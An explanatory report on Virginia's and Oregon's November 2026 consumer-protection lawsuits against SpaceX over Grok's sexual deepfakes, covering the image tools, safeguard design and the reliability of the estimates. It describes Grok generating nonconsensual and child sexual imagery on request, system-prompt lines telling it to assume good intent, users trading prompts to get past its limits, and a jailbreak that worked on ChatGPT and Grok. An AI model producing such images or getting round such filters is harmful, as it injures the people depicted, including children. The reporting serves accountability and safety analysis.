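# Virginia and Oregon's lawsuits against SpaceX over sexual deepfakes made with Grok

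## What are the two lawsuits, and who filed them?

On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Elon Musk's SpaceX and several subsidiaries over sexual images of real people made with Grok, the company's AI chatbot. Jay Jones of Virginia filed in the Circuit Court for the City of Richmond, and Dan Rayfield of Oregon filed in Multnomah County Circuit Court, in Portland. The defendants are Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX), SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp., SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and X Corp. The cases are separate, each brought under its own state's consumer-protection law, but the two offices coordinated them. Both states hired the same outside law firm, led by former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

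Both states allege that the companies promoted Grok and the social network X as safe while failing to stop Grok from making sexual images of people, including children, without their consent. They also allege that, to attract users to a product that trailed its rivals, the companies left out industry-standard safeguards and advertised a "spicy mode" that permitted sexual content. Jones wrote in the Virginia complaint that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature" (quoted in The Record, *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images*, 2026). Rayfield used nearly the same phrase in the Oregon Department of Justice's announcement (Duncan, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

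The states want court orders against the alleged practices, civil penalties (sums paid to the state for each violation), the return of profits and their legal costs. Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report, also lists damages. Virginia is asking for up to $2,500 per violation, according to *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026). Newsweek's *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Oregon demands a jury trial and gives only a minimum for its overall claim, more than $1 million.

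These are the first lawsuits by US states over Grok's sexual images. The city of Baltimore had already sued in March 2026, and its lawyers called it the largest city to do so, according to Reuters' *Baltimore sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok sexual 'deepfakes'* (2026). By the time the states filed, SpaceX also faced more than a dozen suits from individuals who say that Grok generated sexual images of them, some of them as minors.

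SpaceX Super Intelligence, the AI business that runs Grok, issued a statement on the day of the filings. A spokesperson called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", whether real or AI-generated, and blamed users who broke the terms of service and worked to get around the safeguards. The spokesperson also said the company had promptly tightened its protections earlier in the year. Claims Journal noted that the version of the statement posted on X did not directly address the lawsuits.

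### Grok, X and the words for the images

Grok is a chatbot that answers typed requests with text or, in the features at issue here, with a picture or a short video. Musk's AI company, xAI, launched it in 2023. City of Baltimore (2026), the complaint in the Baltimore case, describes it as a generative AI system that reaches consumers through X, the social network formerly called Twitter. People can also use Grok on a website and in its own app. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed its AI business SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, which is why news reports and the attorneys general often still call the business "xAI".

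Grok's connection to X matters to both cases. Oregon alleges that a user could reply to a stranger's post, tag the @grok account and ask it to alter the stranger's photograph. The request and the altered picture could then appear in the same public thread, where other users could see them. Oregon cites SpaceX's own filings to show how large that audience might be. Silverman reports the figures as about 550 million monthly users for Grok and X together in the year to 31 March 2026, of whom roughly 117 million had used Grok's AI features.

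Grok Imagine is Grok's tool for making and editing images and short videos. According to Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), the federation led fifteen groups in asking for an investigation of the feature on 15 August 2025, when it was still part of a standalone app. The states allege that spicy mode, the Grok Imagine setting that permitted sexual content, let users turn an existing photograph of a person into a nude or sexual image or video.

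The cases use several terms for the images, with different meanings. A nonconsensual intimate image (NCII) is a nude or sexual image of a real person, whether a photograph or a computer-generated fake, that someone made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of a minor, including AI-generated imagery where the law covers it. In Washington, for example, the state Attorney General's Office explained in January that the state's ban on possessing or distributing CSAM extends to fabricated depictions.

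"Sexualized image" is the loosest of the three terms. Researchers use it for a category that can include people in underwear or swimwear, so a picture can count as sexualized without being NCII or CSAM. The Virginia Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, lists NCII, "other non-consensual sexualized images" and CSAM as three separate kinds of content that Grok generated.

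Both states cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, of about three million sexualized images in late December 2025 and early January 2026. Those images are not necessarily nudes. The company's November statement says that Grok's protections refuse requests for "explicit" images of real people. A fake picture of a real woman in a bikini may be sexualized without being explicit, so the company's denial may not cover everything the states allege. X's Safety account had claimed more in January, when it announced a block on @grok edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

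### What a state attorney general does, and what a complaint is

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state, who represents it in court and enforces many of its laws, including those against deceiving consumers. Voters elect the attorney general in both Virginia and Oregon, and Jones and Rayfield are both Democrats. Jones told Reuters that attorneys general had "stepped into the breach" on AI because the federal government had done so little to regulate it.

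By the end of January 2026, state attorneys general had already used most of their tools short of a lawsuit in response to Grok. Rob Bonta of California opened an investigation on 14 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Two days later he sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop conduct that the sender considers illegal, according to Insurance Journal's *California Attorney General Issues Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). He gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing about the problem, as the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* records. On 23 January, more than 30 attorneys general, including those of Virginia and Oregon, demanded changes from xAI in a joint letter, which one signatory announced in the Maryland Attorney General's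 Office's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* (2026). Virginia and Oregon are now asking for a court order, which a company cannot choose to ignore as it can a letter.

The cases are civil, not criminal. In a prosecution, the state charges someone with a crime, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and can ask for prison. Jones and Rayfield have charged nobody, but claim that businesses broke the rules of fair dealing with consumers. They are asking for money and changes in conduct, generally under a lower standard of proof. Some coverage blurs this distinction; The Record, for instance, calls the two men "prosecutors". The company's statement also mentions prosecution, but of users who try to make such images. SpaceX has sued at least two people in the United States whom it accuses of using Grok to create CSAM.

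A different kind of suit, brought by a victim, concerns the harm to the people in the pictures. On 23 January 2026, the day of the joint letter, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued two xAI companies in the federal court for the Northern District of California on behalf of herself and everyone in a similar position. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes Grok as a product that "humiliates and sexually exploits women and girls".

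In the announcement, Jones describes the Virginia suit differently, as being about the "millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X", and says the company misled them about the safety of their data and images. On that theory, the companies wronged Virginians by selling something other than what they promised, so a Virginian can be a victim without ever having appeared in a Grok image. A drawback for the people Grok did depict is that civil penalties go to the state rather than to them. Besides broken promises, Rayfield alleges in Oregon's suit that the companies failed to disclose risks they knew about and that some of their practices were "unconscionable", a legal term for conduct that is grossly unfair to the consumer.

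Each state has so far filed a complaint, the document that opens a civil case. In it, the plaintiff names the parties, sets out the facts as it sees them, usually in numbered paragraphs, identifies the laws it believes the defendant broke, and ends with a list of what it wants the court to order. Nobody has tested these claims when the complaint is filed. Baltimore's lawyers, using the standard wording, allege their facts "based on knowledge, the investigation of counsel, and information and belief". "Information and belief" covers things that a plaintiff believes to be true but does not know at first hand. A complaint can still contain solid evidence. Virginia's includes tests by the attorney general's investigators, who found Grok's image moderation inconsistent, according to Claims Journal. But the defendants have not yet had their turn to dispute those tests, and no judge or jury has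 weighed them.

### Timeline

The timeline below runs from the first complaints about Grok Imagine to the filing of the two lawsuits. The December entry gives Virginia's account from its lawsuit, as reported in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| By 15 August 2025 | xAI has launched Grok Imagine, and fifteen groups ask for an investigation | Consumer Federation of America |
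| December 2025 | Grok's image generation and editing features reach all users | OPB |
| 5 January 2026 | The Consumer Federation of America renews its request | Consumer Federation of America |
| 14 January 2026 | California opens an investigation | Bloomberg Law |
| 14 January 2026 | X announces limits on edits to pictures of real people | Silverman |
| 16 January 2026 | California sends xAI a cease-and-desist letter | Insurance Journal |
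| 23 January 2026 | More than 30 attorneys general demand changes from xAI | Maryland Attorney General's Office |
| 23 January 2026 | Jane Doe files a class action in federal court | *Class Action Complaint* |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | Claims Journal |
| 24 March 2026 | Baltimore sues | City of Baltimore |
| October 2026 | SpaceX renames its AI business SpaceX Super Intelligence | Claims Journal |
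| October 2026 | SpaceX tells investors that Virginia is weighing legal action | Stanciuc |
| 23 November 2026 | Virginia and Oregon sue | Virginia Attorney General's Office |

### Where the two cases stand

By 5 December 2026, no further step in either court had been reported, including service of the lawsuits on the companies, a response from them or a hearing date. The summaries for 2 to 4 December in the Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Recent Press Releases* (2026) do not name Grok or SpaceX.

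Twelve days without a response in court is normal at this stage. A plaintiff must first serve the complaint, which means formally delivering it to each defendant. Defendants then usually have some weeks to answer the allegations one by one, ask the judge to dismiss the case, or try to move it from state to federal court. The statement of 23 November went to reporters and to X and was not a response in court.

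## How did Grok's image tools and spicy mode work?

xAI released the image tools behind both suits in stages over about a year. According to *From guardrails to gaslighting*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, xAI introduced image generation with its own model, Aurora, in December 2024 and offered it only to X's Premium+ subscribers. Grok Imagine, a separate app with a "Spicy" setting, was available by August 2025. The Consumer Federation of America quotes an xAI employee as saying the product could "do nudity" and "create realistic videos of humans".

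The federation, an association of consumer groups, and its allies cited both abilities when they asked regulators for an investigation that August. Because they didn't write to xAI, their warning is better evidence that outsiders foresaw the problem than that anyone at the company did. The app also made it somewhat harder that summer to use real photographs, an obstacle the federation later called "friction".

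The companies added image editing to X itself in late 2025, though accounts of the month differ. Virginia says that image generation and editing reached all users in December. Baltimore says in its own suit that X gave users a free clothing-removal feature in August and that the Grok 4.1 model expanded Grok's image abilities in November, as StateScoop reported. The August date seems inconsistent with the federation's description of a separate app, so Baltimore may be treating the app and the later X feature as one. If Virginia's date is right, the wide release came about four months after the federation's warning.

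Once editing was part of X, users could alter a posted photograph by tagging @grok in a reply, without saving the image, opening another app or uploading anything. The person in the photograph had no say. In the January letter, the attorneys general asked xAI to give X users control over whether Grok could edit their content, according to the Maryland Attorney General's Office, which suggests that users did not already have an effective way to refuse.

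The federation focused on this change in its renewed request of 5 January 2026. It accused xAI of choosing to let its own @grok account make nonconsensual intimate images "on command in a public feed", and rejected in advance the excuse that an AI had "gone rogue".

### Two functions that news reports merge

Much of the coverage does not distinguish spicy mode from the editing of strangers' photographs. Claims Journal and Stanciuc, both citing the lawsuits, describe spicy mode as working on existing photographs of people. Silverman, reporting on Oregon's complaint, describes it more narrowly, as turning AI-generated images into sexualized video clips. Unlike a clip of an invented adult, which may depict nobody in particular, a clip made from a photograph has an identifiable victim from the start. Both descriptions could be accurate if Grok Imagine could alter a photograph and then animate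 the result. A developer could have put a safeguard at either step.

In a post on 14 January 2026, Musk wrote that with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". He compared the limit to what an R-rated film can show and said that it would vary with local law. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) reproduces the post in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*. Musk wrote it after the scandal broke, and it does not establish whether the software enforced this rule in December.

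Users who edited images by reply typically started with a photograph of a real person, and descriptions of the process do not mention them turning on spicy mode. A request to put a stranger in a bikini does not require a setting that permits nudity. StateScoop, citing Baltimore's complaint, reports that such requests had become a widespread trend on X by January.

The states therefore base their claims about marketing and motive mainly on spicy mode, which Virginia describes as "built to produce nudity", and their claims about speed and reach mainly on editing inside X. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Generative AI Still Struggles With Intent and Harm* notes that because the tool operated on X, many of its pictures were publicly visible and spread rapidly. The estimate of about three million sexualized images covers pictures that Grok made and posted on X, so it provides very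 little evidence about clips that people made privately in the app.

Virginia alleges that X misled the public in January about @grok edits on X, and that users could still make nonconsensual images afterward in the standalone app and on the website. Images could also harm people without being posted publicly. KQED describes court records in which a woman alleges that her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor, and nobody shared those pictures on X.

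The distinction could help the companies, but only in part. If they can show that spicy mode reliably blocked requests involving real people, Virginia's account of their motive would be weaker, but the claims about editing on X would remain. The allegation of missing safeguards applies to both functions.

### Where a safeguard can sit

An image generator is a model trained on a very large number of captioned pictures to produce images that match a description. Its developer can restrict its output at several points.

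Developers can first limit what a model produces through its training data. A model trained on few nude pictures is less able to generate them, and a developer can also remove pictures of children from the data. But a company that wants to offer adult content needs a model that can produce nudity. It then depends on later checks to control who appears nude, so a spicy mode gives up much of the protection that careful training data could provide. *When Guardrails Collapse*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues more broadly that safety depends on a system's data, incentives and governance, and is not a layer that a company can add after release.

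A developer can next screen the user's prompt before the generator starts, using a filter that refuses plainly abusive requests and flags doubtful ones. This works less well for photo edits, because the words of the request may be innocent. Someone asking Grok to change a person's clothes might be trying on a jacket or harassing a classmate, and which it is depends on the picture, the result and whether the person agreed.

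For that reason, an image editor can also check the photograph. It might block sexual edits whenever it detects a real face, any edit of someone who looks like a child, or all edits of real people. The last option would prevent most abuse of strangers' photographs, but it would also stop people from retouching their own family pictures.

A further filter can check the finished picture before anyone sees it. In *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, Georges, an AI-safety specialist at AetherLab, recommends checking both the prompt and the output, even when the prompt looks harmless. He also wants several monitoring systems separate from the generator, because "you can't rely on the generator to self-police". He calls these changes easy but concedes that he does not know exactly how xAI's checks work. AetherLab also wants to sell this sort of testing to the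 industry.

After release, staff can watch how people use the tool and fix gaps in its safeguards as they appear. On X this should have been easier than usual, at least for the most visible abuse, because users requested and received pictures in public threads.

### What the states say was missing

Oregon alleges that Grok lacked several protections that the state calls industry standard. Silverman lists them as adequate red-teaming before release, filters on prompts and outputs, evaluation by independent third parties, and effective monitoring of the ways users got past restrictions. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave so that the developer can fix the problems before the public finds them.

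Because of the words "adequate" and "effective", Oregon's case, as Silverman reports it, requires only that xAI's tests and filters fell short, not that it had none. The company's November statement describes classifiers, programs that sort content into allowed and forbidden, which screen every prompt and check every output. The statement is in the present tense and gives no starting date, so it could be entirely true today and Oregon could still be right about December 2025. The companies presumably hold the records that would settle the point, such as test reports from before the release and the filter settings in use that month.

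Outside groups evaluated Grok after its public release. *Grok and @grok on X*, a review by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, found "unacceptable risks for teen users". The review attributed these risks to weak guardrails and poor identification of teenagers, and concluded that the connection to X made them worse by letting harmful content spread. It came too late to prevent the deepfake controversy, which it discusses. Independent evaluations protect people best when developers get the results before they release the product.

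Virginia alleges that users openly traded prompts for getting past Grok's limits and that the companies did not promptly respond, according to OPB. The openness matters because it is harder for a company to explain missing a method that users discuss in public, especially on its own network, than one that a few people share in private.

Virginia's most concrete evidence about the design is Grok's system prompt, which the companies published. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. According to Virginia, Grok's contained an instruction to "assume good intent", a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage, and few restrictions on sexual content.

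These instructions are valuable evidence because the companies wrote them, so nobody has to infer them from Grok's behavior. Some of the wording has innocent explanations. Eighteen- and nineteen-year-olds are both teenagers and adults, people often call grown women girls, and a chatbot told to assume bad intent will refuse many harmless requests. Those explanations are much harder to defend in a product that also makes sexual images, where wrongly trusting a user can produce CSAM. But a system prompt is only one of the controls on a model, and the companies could answer that separate filters caught what these instructions let through. They would then have to show that the filters existed and worked.

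### The alleged motive

Both states allege that the gaps were a way to win users for a product that trailed its rivals. Virginia alleges that while other chatbot makers were growing worried about nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, Musk led a decision to build a strategy around sexual content to set Grok apart and make money. According to the complaint, as quoted by The Record, Musk and his colleagues "saw a market opportunity for more profits".

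Jones writes that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". He accuses the companies of deliberately leaving the protections weak because that suited the business, rather than of carelessness in trying to block abuse.

Virginia alleges in one passage that the companies "stripped out" industry-standard safeguards and in another that they "declined to implement" them, so it is unclear exactly what they did. Removing a working safeguard suggests a more deliberate choice than never building one. The Consumer Federation of America's account gives some support to the claim that they removed safeguards, since the separate app of August 2025 made it harder to use real photographs and, a few months later, @grok was altering strangers' pictures on request. However, these were different products, and launching a new feature without an older one's obstacle is not quite the same as removing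 that obstacle.

As part of its evidence for intent, Virginia points out that the companies promoted Grok for its "rebellious streak", and that from the outset xAI advertised a chatbot that would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". This seems the weakest part of the argument, because Grok answered in text when it launched in 2023, and a "spicy question" could just as well be about politics or religion. The slogan shows that xAI wanted a reputation for refusing less than its rivals, but not that anyone was planning a tool for undressing people. The use of "spicy" two years later as the name of a sexual setting is better evidence, because the meaning there is plain.

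Allowing sexual content is a separate decision from allowing sexual images of real people. A company can lawfully sell much adult fiction, and Musk says the setting was only for invented adults. To connect the two decisions, the states need to show that the people in charge knew the tool would be used on real photographs, or learned this soon after release and carried on.

Oregon alleges that, starting in 2025, xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected online child exploitation to the CyberTipline, the reporting system of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Silverman, citing the complaint, reports that fewer than 13,500 of them initially gave investigators enough information to act on. The reports are some evidence that the company knew about suspected abuse, since it was detecting it in large quantities. They also show that it had some monitoring, which the companies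 can cite in their defense, though reports that investigators cannot use do little to protect children. The reported totals do not separate images made by Grok from other material.

According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, more than thirty public-interest and technology groups had also written to the White House about Grok months before the flood of images, when AI safety experts were warning that the model's safeguards did not match its capabilities. The groups complained about Grok in general, whereas the federation's August letter had named the image tool.

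StateScoop reports that, according to Baltimore's complaint, Musk joined the bikini trend on 31 December by posting a Grok-made picture of himself from his own account. The joke suggests that the head of the company knew by then what people were using the editor for, though it does not prove that he approved of what others were doing to women and children.

Virginia also infers a motive from Grok's growth and the paywall that followed. The Record reports that Grok's user base "exploded" in December as people discovered how easily they could make a realistic nude from a single photograph. When the companies restricted image features on X to paying subscribers in January, Virginia alleges, they did not stop the abuse but "simply made that generation profitable". Popular AI points out that a paywall changes who can request an edit, but the tool still has to decide which edits to allow. Growth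 and revenue show that the companies benefited, but don't prove that they planned to. A paywall also serves a second purpose, since paying users are easier to trace.

All of this evidence was public or came from public bodies, and OPB notes that both suits draw heavily on investigative reporting by news outlets. News reports of the complaints do not mention an internal message in which anyone at xAI proposed weakening protections to win users, or give the basis for the allegation that Musk led the decision. The states may get such records if the cases reach discovery, when each side must hand over documents. For now, the case for a deliberate strategy rests on inferences from marketing, design and timing. Those inferences are reasonable, and considerably stronger for the weeks after the abuse became obvious than for the months before.

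### Were the missing protections an industry standard?

Virginia argues that most major AI developers designed their products so that people could not use them to make sexualized images. xAI's advertising gives this some support. The company boasted of answering questions that "most other AI systems" reject, which implies that its rivals were stricter, at least with text.

Virginia's claim is too strong as a description of results, though. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Mindgard found that a method that had made ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent images also worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Experts quoted by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East said that the Grok episode mirrored problems across generative AI. According to that article, most safety controls exist to prevent mistakes, but people who make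 abusive deepfakes usually act deliberately, and determined users are much harder to stop.

The companies can argue that if the leading competitor's filters also fail, a failure at Grok does not by itself prove that xAI left out a safeguard everyone else had. Their November statement, which blamed users who got around the safeguards, is consistent with this argument.

Mindgard found that a skilled tester could defeat ChatGPT's filter, whereas the federation complained in January that @grok made sexual images of people on command, in public. Many of the requests in the bikini trend appear to have been simple commands. Mindgard's finding also dates from seven months after the release on X, and as Axios describes it, the test was not about editing photographs of real people.

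So the states have a good case that having safeguards was normal, but not if they mean that other companies' safeguards could not fail. It would be more useful to compare what rival image editors did in December 2025 when an ordinary user uploaded a stranger's photograph and plainly asked for a sexualized version. News coverage of the two complaints does not mention such a test.

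## How many sexualized images did Grok make, and how sound are the estimates?

The states' figure of about three million sexualized images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, published on 22 January 2026. The researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made and posted on X from 29 December 2025 through 8 January 2026. They used an AI tool to identify photorealistic sexualized images of people. An image qualified if it showed someone in a sexual position, angle or situation, someone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. To find images of children, they used an AI-assisted process and then checked by hand that the person was clearly under 18.

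The researchers counted 12,995 sexualized images in a sample of 20,000, or 65%. In the same sample, 101 images, or 0.5%, appeared to be sexualized images of children. Each sampled image represents about 231 on X, which gives estimated totals of 3,002,712 sexualized images and 23,338 that appeared to be of children.

### Checking the numbers

Three million images in eleven days works out to about 190 a minute. Sexualized images of children averaged about one every 41 seconds. Silverman reports that Oregon uses both rates in its complaint. Use of the tool rose steeply over the eleven days, so the pace on the busiest days must have been higher than these averages.

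Some coverage gets the period wrong. According to The Record, the lawsuits allege that Grok made the three million images in "just eight days", which would mean about 260 a minute. Silverman's account of Oregon's complaint has the correct dates, so the mistake is either in Virginia's complaint or in The Record's article. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* has the right number of days but ends the period on 9 January, a day late.

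A different random sample would have given different totals. The sample had almost 13,000 sexualized images, so the margin of error for their total is about 1% either way. Only 101 of them were of children, and the usual 95% margin on a count that small is about 20%. The total number of sexualized images of children on X could therefore be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, or one every 34 to 50 seconds.

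The AI tool's mistakes could affect the estimate much more than sampling error. The researchers report that the tool has an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of flagged images that were sexualized with the share of sexualized images that the tool flagged. If false alarms and misses were about equally common, they would roughly cancel out in the total. If nearly all the mistakes were false alarms, the true figure would be about 2.7 million, and if nearly all were misses, it would be about 3.3 million.

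The estimate for children is probably low. It includes only people who were clearly under 18, so it tends to leave out older teenagers. Checking by hand removes images that were wrongly flagged but cannot recover those the AI-assisted step missed. The researchers also took steps to avoid viewing CSAM, which may have kept some of the worst images out of the count.

On 14 January Musk wrote that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images generated by Grok, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The study's 101 images don't directly contradict him, because its definition includes pictures of children in swimwear.

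A bigger limitation for the lawsuits is that the researchers did not collect the prompts or the original photographs. They could not tell an altered picture of a stranger from a picture of an invented adult, and they did not know whether the people shown had consented or whether the original was already sexualized. If a woman asked Grok to edit a photograph of herself to show her in a bikini, the result would count toward the three million. The study therefore does not estimate the number of NCII images, and the states cannot use its total as that number.

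### The New York Times count

The New York Times made its own estimate from different data. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, and that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were most likely sexualized images of women.

The reporters took the total from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to find images containing women and the other to identify sexual ones. They then checked a selection by hand. They do not say how they chose the 525,000 images. The sample is so large that chance would hardly affect the result, but the result could be skewed if the images were unrepresentative.

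The two totals are consistent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's period includes two more days, 29 and 30 December, and its total is about 200,000 images higher. The Times separately counted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, and about 200,000 of those could have come from the last two days if use was already rising.

The disagreement is mostly about how many of the images to call sexualized. The Times counted only women and described its estimate as conservative, while the center counted everyone and included anyone in swimwear. The estimates differ by about 1.2 million images. Children account for only about 23,000 of these, and the two extra days for perhaps 140,000. The rest must be mainly images of men, or images of women that the Times's models did not classify as sexualized. Neither publication gives a breakdown.

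The Times count helps the states partly because the companies could accuse the center of bias, given its history with Musk. He sued it in 2023 over data it had collected from X for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was still pending in January, according to Conger and colleagues. But bias at the center would not explain why the Times, using its own data and a narrower definition, still found 1.8 million sexualized images.

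According to the Times figures, Grok posted about fourteen times as many images in the nine days from 31 December as in the nine days before. Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to 31 December, when Musk posted the picture of himself in a bikini. The center dates it to 29 December, shortly after he announced one-click editing on X. The earlier date suggests that the product's design caused the surge and the later one suggests that Musk's promotion did, though both could have contributed.

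### Other estimates and what they leave out

Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes, monitored the @grok account for 24 hours in early January. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 110 a minute, well below the center's average. Yet she classed 85% of Grok's images as sexualized, a higher share than anyone else found, TechSpot (2026) reports. Grok may have made fewer images than average that day, or she may have seen fewer of its posts.

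Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, estimated a far lower rate of roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute on 31 December. The company called this estimate "conservative", according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Copyleaks counted only nonconsensual images in the stream it was watching, near the beginning of the surge.

| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Share of images | Average per minute |
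|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Photorealistic sexualized images of anyone | 65% | 190 |
| New York Times (Conger and colleagues) | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% | At least 140 |
| Genevieve Oh (Bloomberg; TechSpot) | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% | 110 |
| Copyleaks (Indicator) | 31 December | Nonconsensual sexualized images in the stream it watched | Not given | 1 |

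None of the four estimates covers what people made privately in Grok's app or on its website, and that omission could be large, especially for children. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against CSAM, found that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes a lawsuit in which a young woman from Wyoming alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 CSAM-related images from one photograph of her as a child. If that is true, he alone made nearly a third as many images as the center estimated for children across all of X.

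### How long the images of children stayed public

The center also found that 29 of the 101 images of children in its sample were still in public posts on X on 15 January, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*. This is the "nearly 30 percent" that Oregon cites. Scaling up the 29 images in the same way as the other figures would give about 6,700 such images still public on X, but an estimate based on so few images could be off by more than a third.

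News reports of the delay may be too harsh on X. Silverman writes that the images remained public a week or more after the study identified them, and The Record reports that they remained public that long after someone "flagged" them. But 15 January was only a week after the sample ended, so the researchers could hardly have identified all the images a week earlier. The dates better support the weaker claim that the images were still up a week or more after Grok posted them. The difference matters because ignoring a complaint about an image is worse than failing to find it.

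The Record reports that many of the images remained available at separate web addresses after they were removed from X. A count of public posts would not include those copies.

### The CyberTipline figures

Oregon's complaint uses a second kind of count, the number of reports sent to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to Silverman, the state alleges that xAI and X Corp. together sent 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, after Grok Imagine's launch on X. That is an increase of 88%.

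NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains that US companies must report suspected CSAM, online enticement and child sex trafficking when they become aware of them. The duty applies regardless of who made the material, so it covers an old photograph that someone uploads to X as well as an image from Grok.

Much of the January total probably came from the social network. Fernández (2026), who heads xAI's government affairs in the Americas, told Senator Chuck Grassley in a 22 April letter that xAI had submitted over 127,000 reports so far in 2026. Even if xAI had sent all of those in January, X Corp. would have had to send about 93,000 to reach Oregon's figure.

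xAI later gave a lower number. In a July suit against a user, which Techdirt quotes, it put its reports for 2026 at 73,604. A running total cannot fall, so either the two figures count different things or one of them is wrong. If the July figure is right, X Corp. sent at least 146,000 reports in January, more than both companies together had sent in December.

Oregon's other CyberTipline numbers, 135,000 reports of which fewer than 13,500 were usable at first, cover xAI alone. They seem to come from data that NCMEC gave to Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. The committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) describes more than 90% of xAI's 2025 reports as originally "inactionable" because they contained too little information about the user, which matches Oregon's numbers.

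According to the committee, NCMEC met xAI's staff about the problem in 2025 and eventually had to raise it with X Corp., after which xAI resubmitted all its past reports with fuller information. Fernández gives a more favorable account, writing that xAI "promptly" arranged a meeting and had resubmitted reports for 28,255 users by 10 January. NCMEC confirms that xAI's reporting improved significantly in early 2026. However, the plaintiff in the Wyoming case alleges that xAI's tip in February contained only the original photograph, and that the company did not respond when police asked for the thousands of generated images and for IP address information.

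The 13,500 figure measures how well xAI reported abusive material, not how much Grok produced. Under the Wyoming allegation, a single tip could represent more than 7,000 images, so the two can be only loosely related.

### What a rise in reports can mean

More abuse may explain the increase between December and January, and the timing is consistent with that. But NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that CyberTipline figures don't measure how common a crime is or show the full extent of exploitation on a platform. The number could also have risen for several other reasons.

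The resubmitted reports are the most obvious possible explanation for the increase. xAI finished sending them by 10 January, and the increase Oregon cites is about 103,000 reports, fewer than xAI filed in 2025. If NCMEC counted each corrected report as a new one, and xAI sent most of them in January, they could account for much or all of the increase. That might also explain why xAI's total for 2026 was higher in April than in July. Neither xAI nor NCMEC has said publicly how they counted the resubmissions, so this is only a possibility, but Oregon should rule it out before relying on the increase.

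Reports also rise when a company looks harder for abusive images. Meta told Grassley that its own totals were high because it had invested in detection. Meta has an interest in saying so, but the point is sound, and by mid-January X had good reason to search more carefully. Reports rise with traffic too, because more people posting means more uploads of every kind, including illegal ones. Conger and colleagues report that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said a four-day surge in early January had brought the highest engagement in the network's history. Some of that traffic may have come from people using Grok to undress strangers, in which case the tool would also have raised the number of reports indirectly.

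Many reports can also turn out to be wrong. Amazon reported about 1.1 million suspected cases in 2025 and, after human review, found that 99.6% were false positives, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). The total also depends on how a company groups its reports. Discord told Grassley it would combine reports into 12-hour batches to reduce duplicates, according to the committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire, Prompts Improved Reporting* (2026).

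A change in reporting law can sharply increase reports of a crime without a matching increase in the crime itself. After Congress required companies to report child sex trafficking, such reports rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025, according to NCMEC. That change came too early to explain Oregon's figures.

Better data should exist, because NCMEC already sorts AI-related reports by how the offender used the technology, and by August 2026 xAI had started including image-generation prompts in its reports where relevant. Oregon would have much stronger evidence than the combined total if it could get the December and January reports separated by company, by whether Grok made the image, and by whether the report was new.

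### What the counts prove for the two cases

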